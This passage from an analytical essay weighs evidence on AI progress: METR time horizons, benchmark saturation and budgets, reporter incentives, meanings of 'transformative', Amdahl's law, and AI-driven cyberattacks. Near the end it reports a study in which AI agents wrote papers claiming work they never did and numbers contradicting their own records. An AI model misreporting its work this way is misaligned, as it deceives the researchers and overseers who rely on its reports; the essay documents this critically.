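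For a 27-hour horizon, that factor gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of doubling, this error is equivalent to only about four months of progress. The uncertainty therefore matters a great deal for deciding what to delegate to a model today, but much less for estimating how fast models are improving. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

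The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal jumps on METR's graph always mean equal progress. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption was close to right, and human time predicted difficulty well overall.

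The method may not fit other kinds of work as well. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier attempt by METR to use it on video understanding, where how long people took on a task had little to do with whether a model succeeded. They also see no reason to assume that very long software tasks will follow the same pattern as shorter ones.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, reports that METR's estimate of the pace of progress rose considerably in early 2026, when the group added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

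The most important objection is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people, knowledge of earlier work, and unwritten goals. METR says much the same on its website, where it compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, because the people it timed had no prior knowledge of the project. It also reports that models do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. METR explicitly denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean AI can automate all jobs, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

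Results from METR's November update, which included some tasks that require judgement, suggest that the difference between tidy tasks and real work is large. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

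The other evidence comes from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from METR's results to estimate the companies' models' time horizon, which here means the length of task they can complete with 80% reliability. The estimate was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the horizon in Google's. However, the extrapolation was based on other benchmark scores, not on horizons that METR had measured for the same models. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution about extrapolating to real work, but it does not undermine METR's measurements on its own tasks.

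This pattern fits Kambhampati's prediction about fields with checkers, but it doesn't rule out that AI could transform those fields, and software is one of the largest of them.

### Ceilings, budgets and versions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam as a response to saturation, since models had scored above 90% on popular older benchmarks.

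The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be far below 100%. ExploitGym asks models to build attacks from 898 software flaws, but it estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack. Epoch AI therefore treats 65% as a perfect score. A model that exploited 400 of the flaws would score 45%, which is about 69% of that maximum.

Computing budgets affect scores just as much. The AI Security Institute gives models up to 100 million tokens for a run on its simulated networks, and a smaller budget might end a run that would have succeeded. Budgets also include the number of attempts. OpenAI reports results on its simulated networks as pass@16, which counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while many other hacking benchmarks count single attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts would score 5% on single attempts and 56% on pass@16.

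Two scores that seem to be for the same model can be for different versions of it, as in some comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The time horizon METR added for Mythos Preview in May 2026 is also for the weaker early version.

### Who reports the results

Almost everyone who publishes evidence about these models has something to gain from how people read it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to models, so they benefit when a new one looks like a major advance. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security sell security tools, so they benefit when readers conclude that the system around a model matters more than the model. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations, and its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes its aim of assessing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. That cause would attract less support if models seemed weak.

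None of this makes a result false. Bruce Schneier dismissed the Mythos announcement as PR in April. In a podcast interview in May, he said he believed the model was both real and marketing, according to the list of interviews in his *Published Articles*. Asking whether someone without the same interest can check the result is better than guessing at motives, and the same test should apply to laboratories and security vendors.

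By that standard, some of the best evidence from each side is about equally good. Curl's maintainers decided which of AISLE's reports described real vulnerabilities, and the maintainers of other projects decided which of Anthropic's findings to fix, so the companies' interests hardly matter. Anthropic's tens of thousands of unreviewed candidates are much weaker evidence. Vidoc's success in finding both operating system flaws is also much weaker evidence, because Vidoc didn't say how many false alarms came with it. Semgrep's August comparison included its own product, so it calls for the same caution as a laboratory's tests of its own models.

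Results that go against the interest of whoever reports them deserve extra weight. Anthropic's system card shows how heavily Mythos Preview's Firefox result depended on two easy flaws. Stanislav Fort of AISLE published the high false-alarm rates of the small models he had praised. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model came top of Google's own Humanity's First Exam.

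Outside evaluators are not fully independent either, because they often need a company's permission to see the evidence. In late 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help its competitors. METR used its right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the estimate itself, and METR says the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

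## What "transformative" means, and whether it depends on how the models work

People who agree about what a model has done can still disagree about whether it is transformative, because they may mean different things by the word. Some mean a change within one field, where a rare or expensive task becomes routine and experts have to change how they work. Others mean a change across the whole economy, like the one electricity brought. A few mean a path to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation builds a better one, until AI outperforms people at nearly everything.

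| Sense | Example | Evidence that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| One field | AI proofs in mathematics | Experts in the field work differently |
| Whole economy | Electricity | Jobs, prices and output change in most industries |
| Path to superintelligence | AI that designs better AI | AI research advances with little help from people |

A technology can be transformative in one sense and not in another. Electricity changed the whole economy, but it did not automate the design of better power stations. A technology also doesn't have to spread quickly to be transformative. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call electricity and the internet both transformative and "normal", and they expect AI to spread slowly too.

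Yann LeCun's views show how easily the senses of "transformative" get mixed up. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he told the VivaTech conference in 2026 that language models offer no path to human-level intelligence, and rejected Dario Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses in a data centre. But he also called the models superhuman at translation and some coding, and compared them to the printing press, which he credits with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He therefore denies that language models lead to superintelligence but suggests they could change society enormously.

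People can also be judging AI at different points in time. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call AI "underwhelming in daily use", which is a judgement about the present, and call its trajectory terrifying, which is a forecast.

### "It only predicts tokens, so it can't transform anything"

Spelled out, this inference has three premises:

1. The models only predict tokens.
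2. A system that only predicts tokens can't reason.
3. Only a system that reasons can transform anything.

Even if the first two premises were true, the third is false. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that Melanie Mitchell mentions, changed computational biology, and hardly anyone feels the need to say it reasons. LeCun made the same point in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024): "we don't need to have human-level AI to transform the world." His examples included protein prediction, automatic braking in cars and software that removes illegal content from social networks.

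AlphaFold is a good counterexample for the one-field sense of "transformative", but it supports little beyond that, because it does one narrow task and biologists can test its predictions in a laboratory.

The inference is harder to dismiss when it is about superintelligence. Subbarao Kambhampati's hypothesis implies that models do well only where developers can supply huge numbers of checked examples. AI research also requires people to choose questions and judge results for which no checker exists. If models can't learn to do that, they can't take over the research, and the loop of AI improving AI won't start. In that case, how models work would affect how much they change the world. But nobody has established that models are limited in this way.

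In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős, which was new knowledge by any ordinary standard. LeCun's later comparison of language models with the printing press is wrong in one respect, because he described them as a way to spread knowledge rather than generate it.

### From real reasoning to rapid change

The reverse inference, from "the models really reason" to "everything will soon change", also depends on an unstated premise, that a shortage of reasoning is what is delaying change.

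Drug development is the example that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on work that AI can do, and AI does that work s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug takes 12 years, of which 4 go on discovery and 8 on trials:

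| Change | Total time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 years |
| Discovery 10 times as fast | 8.4 years |
| Discovery 1,000 times as fast | 8.0 years |
| Discovery 10 times as fast, trials half as long | 4.4 years |

Making discovery a hundred times faster saves less than five months, while halving the length of the trials saves four years. These savings are the same whether the model that speeds up discovery reasons or retrieves.

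Someone who expects rapid change can reply that f won't stay fixed, because better models might help design shorter trials or replace parts of them with simulation. This is fair, but it needs an argument about trials and regulators, and showing that the model reasons doesn't provide one.

### Four combinations

Views about mechanism and views about effects can therefore combine in four ways:

| | Expects large effects | Expects limited effects |
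|---|---|---|
| Thinks the models reason | Sébastien Bubeck | No clear holder |
| Doubts it | Yann LeCun | Writers who treat AI as mostly marketing |

Bubeck, who says that OpenAI's model reasons like a human, told Quanta Magazine that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing why they can. He also said that the aim is to speed up scientific research. Amodei expects much larger effects.

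Many writers outside the laboratories doubt both that AI reasons and that it will have large effects. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, describes a political left that has convinced itself that AI is something to mock and ignore, and quotes the magazine *n+1*, which called the word "intelligence" the industry's greatest feat of marketing. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) takes a related but more careful, scholarly view. It objects that journalists and even some researchers credit AI with understanding and general reasoning without good grounds, and that many promises about AI lack evidence. This is a weaker claim than predicting that little will change, because a promise can lack evidence and still come true.

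Nobody prominent in this debate seems to hold that the models truly reason but will have only limited effects. The position is coherent, since a brilliant employee may change little at a badly run company. Kapoor and colleagues come closest, but they call AI transformative, and their argument doesn't depend on whether the models reason.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues published their essay in November 2026 to announce a new research organisation, STABL. They consider advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of societal change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They also want institutions to reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

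They place themselves on a chart that shows how seriously people take AI's potential on one axis and the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects on the other. They say many AI executives take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology down. People in the opposite corner know the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. The essay faults this group for stopping too early. They point out, for example, that trials take years, but don't ask whether trials could be faster.

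A system can also disappoint after people adopt it. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in validation but failed in hospitals.

The essay's most disputable empirical claim is that a "growing chasm" separates how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers from how well it does on open-ended ones. Part of the evidence comes from the group's own project, CRUX. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the researchers chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.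 A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result from Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the best attempts would have raised it to 51.5.

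These tests are good evidence of a gap, with two reservations. First, both tests compared agents with research that had already succeeded. Most research ideas fail, so a capable person given the same question and budget might have failed too. Second, one round of tests can't show that a gap is *growing*. That would require running the same test on successive models, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

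The boundary may not follow checkability closely either. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures on its own agents. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and did best at monitoring training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model. Developers can usually test such software, so having a way to check the work doesn't by itself guarantee success.

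### The case for fast change

Owen and Bye note that the leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. People who expect fast change think this avoids most of the bottlenecks, because a laboratory can change how it does its own research without waiting for hospitals, courts or regulators. If AI speeds up that research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. By the time the rest of society has to adapt, the systems may be far more capable than any person.

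Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known forecasters of this kind, whose scenario *AI 2027* follows roughly this course. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suggests that the slower picture is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right about some readers, but it isn't evidence against that picture, and one could say the same of many hopeful forecasts about AI.

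Recent evidence from inside the companies gives the fast view some support. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, and METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling is still far from an explosion, as Amdahl's law helps to show. If AI instantly did the work that takes up half of researchers' time, research would go twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 90% of that time, and a hundredfold speed-up would require 99%. Each further gain means taking over more of what people still do, which at present seems to include choosing questions and judging whether an idea has worked.

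So the two camps disagree more about those last few per cent than about today's models. Kapoor and colleagues say they take self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it. If agents began to pass tests like theirs, the argument that institutions set the pace would be much weaker for AI research, though a clinical trial would still take years.

### Cybersecurity as a test case

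Hacking is a good field for testing these distinctions because people have measured both what the models can do and what attackers are doing with AI.

The models' abilities have clearly grown. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, the Institute's hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger security than the corporate network that Mythos Preview completed in April, and its designers did not plant a way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Institute tested them with their safeguards off, so an ordinary customer couldn't expect the same help.

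On the same day, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency had sounded much calmer a week earlier. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

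The two statements are compatible because the December title is about what AI can do, while the November finding is about what attackers had done. Those attackers mostly weren't using the strongest models. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the post by NCSC specialists that Martin describes, discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", scaffolds that security staff built to test their own defences. Criminals combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

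An attack doesn't have to be novel to change the field, since cheapness can be enough. A criminal's expected profit from a target is

p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a success is worth, and c is the cost of trying. Take a small firm where V is $1,000 and p is 5%, so an attempt is worth $50 on average. If a skilled person's time costs $200, the criminal loses $150 per attempt and leaves the firm alone. If an agent costs $5, each attempt makes $45, and thousands of similar firms become worth attacking. The technique and its success rate are the same as before. This fits the NCSC's account, in which the agents are quick, exhaustive and cheap, and can find a forgotten password or key within minutes.

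Whether that counts as transformative again depends on the sense of the word. It probably does for a small firm that relied on being too uninteresting to attack, but the firm's best response is to take the basic precautions that security experts have recommended for years. The agents are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily, at least until someone builds a stealthier framework.

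Bruce Schneier considers Mythos an incremental step but still expects a sea change. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he and David Lie argue that the models work best on software like that in their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. On its own, Mythos would then be least useful against medical devices or industrial control systems. But an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the missing expertise and use the model to multiply it, so the model's weakness would protect these systems only from people who don't understand them.

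### Why attack counts don't isolate one model

The most dramatic figures come from Japan. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission counts reports from businesses of personal data leaking through unauthorised access:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
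| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The total of 2,094 in six and a half months was up from 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The 260 million in that title is about twice Japan's population because many people appear in more than one breach. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, says AI tools powered many of the attacks.

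The commission's table doesn't record which attacks involved AI, let alone which model. It also counts reports rather than attacks:

reports = attempted attacks × success rate × reports per successful attack

From September to early October, the daily number of reports rose 5.1-fold. Attackers might have made 5.1 times as many attempts. Reports would also rise about that much (5.2-fold) if attempts only doubled but the success rate rose by 30% and each breach produced twice as many reports.

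The number of reports per breach may have risen. The commission notes that when a company outsources its data handling, both it and its contractor may report the same event. One break-in at a contractor with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Nippon.com headline from December, suggests that this kind of breach has become more common. The figures are also preliminary and leave out most financial and telecommunications firms.

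Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks wouldn't measure the effect of a particular model. The frameworks, the price of running them and the supply of stolen access may all have changed at about the same time. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so a wave of attacks that relied on cheap open models is little evidence of Mythos's effect. To isolate one model's contribution, investigators would need to know which model each attacker used and what that attacker would have achieved with a different one.

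A flat count wouldn't show that AI had no effect, either, because defenders use it too. According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That was on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC reported the marked rise. The two findings are consistent if attackers were mostly using old vulnerabilities rather than newly discovered ones.

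Installing fixes also slows defenders down. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates they will have to apply quickly. If a hospital takes months to install a fix, attackers have that time to study it and exploit the flaw. How much harm they do depends heavily on the hospital's maintenance schedule, as Kapoor and colleagues would predict.

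On 5 December, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Together with the British and Japanese evidence, this makes it very likely that attackers are using AI much more than they did in the spring. It doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

### Where the mechanism matters

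Bubeck's preference for talking about results is reasonable in mathematics, where people can check the answers. It is less reasonable where nobody checks.

Users can partly judge a model's reliability by sampling its answers. If a hospital checks 300 of a model's answers and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would give 300 correct answers in a row only 5% of the time. But this holds only if later questions resemble those in the sample. When they don't, the hospital needs some reason to think the model's method will still work, which is a question about mechanism. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

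An AI agent's unchecked work can be very bad. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied research directions from their own unpublished work and set the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The papers looked like real follow-ups, so a reader who judged them by appearance could easily have trusted them.

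Invented results don't by themselves show that a model can't reason. People who reason well can also invent results, and training that rewards a convincing paper could lead a system that reasons to do the same. Proof that models reason would show that they can work out an answer, but to trust an unchecked answer, people also need to know that the model will report honestly what it did.

How a model works also matters for predicting where it will fail. Suppose a company uses a strong model to scan a power station's software and the model finds no flaws. If the model has a general procedure for analysing programs, that is fairly good evidence that the software is sound. But if Schneier and Lie are right that it does best on familiar kinds of code, the result may mean only that the model has seen little software like this, and an attacker who knows the power station could still guide the same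 model to a flaw.
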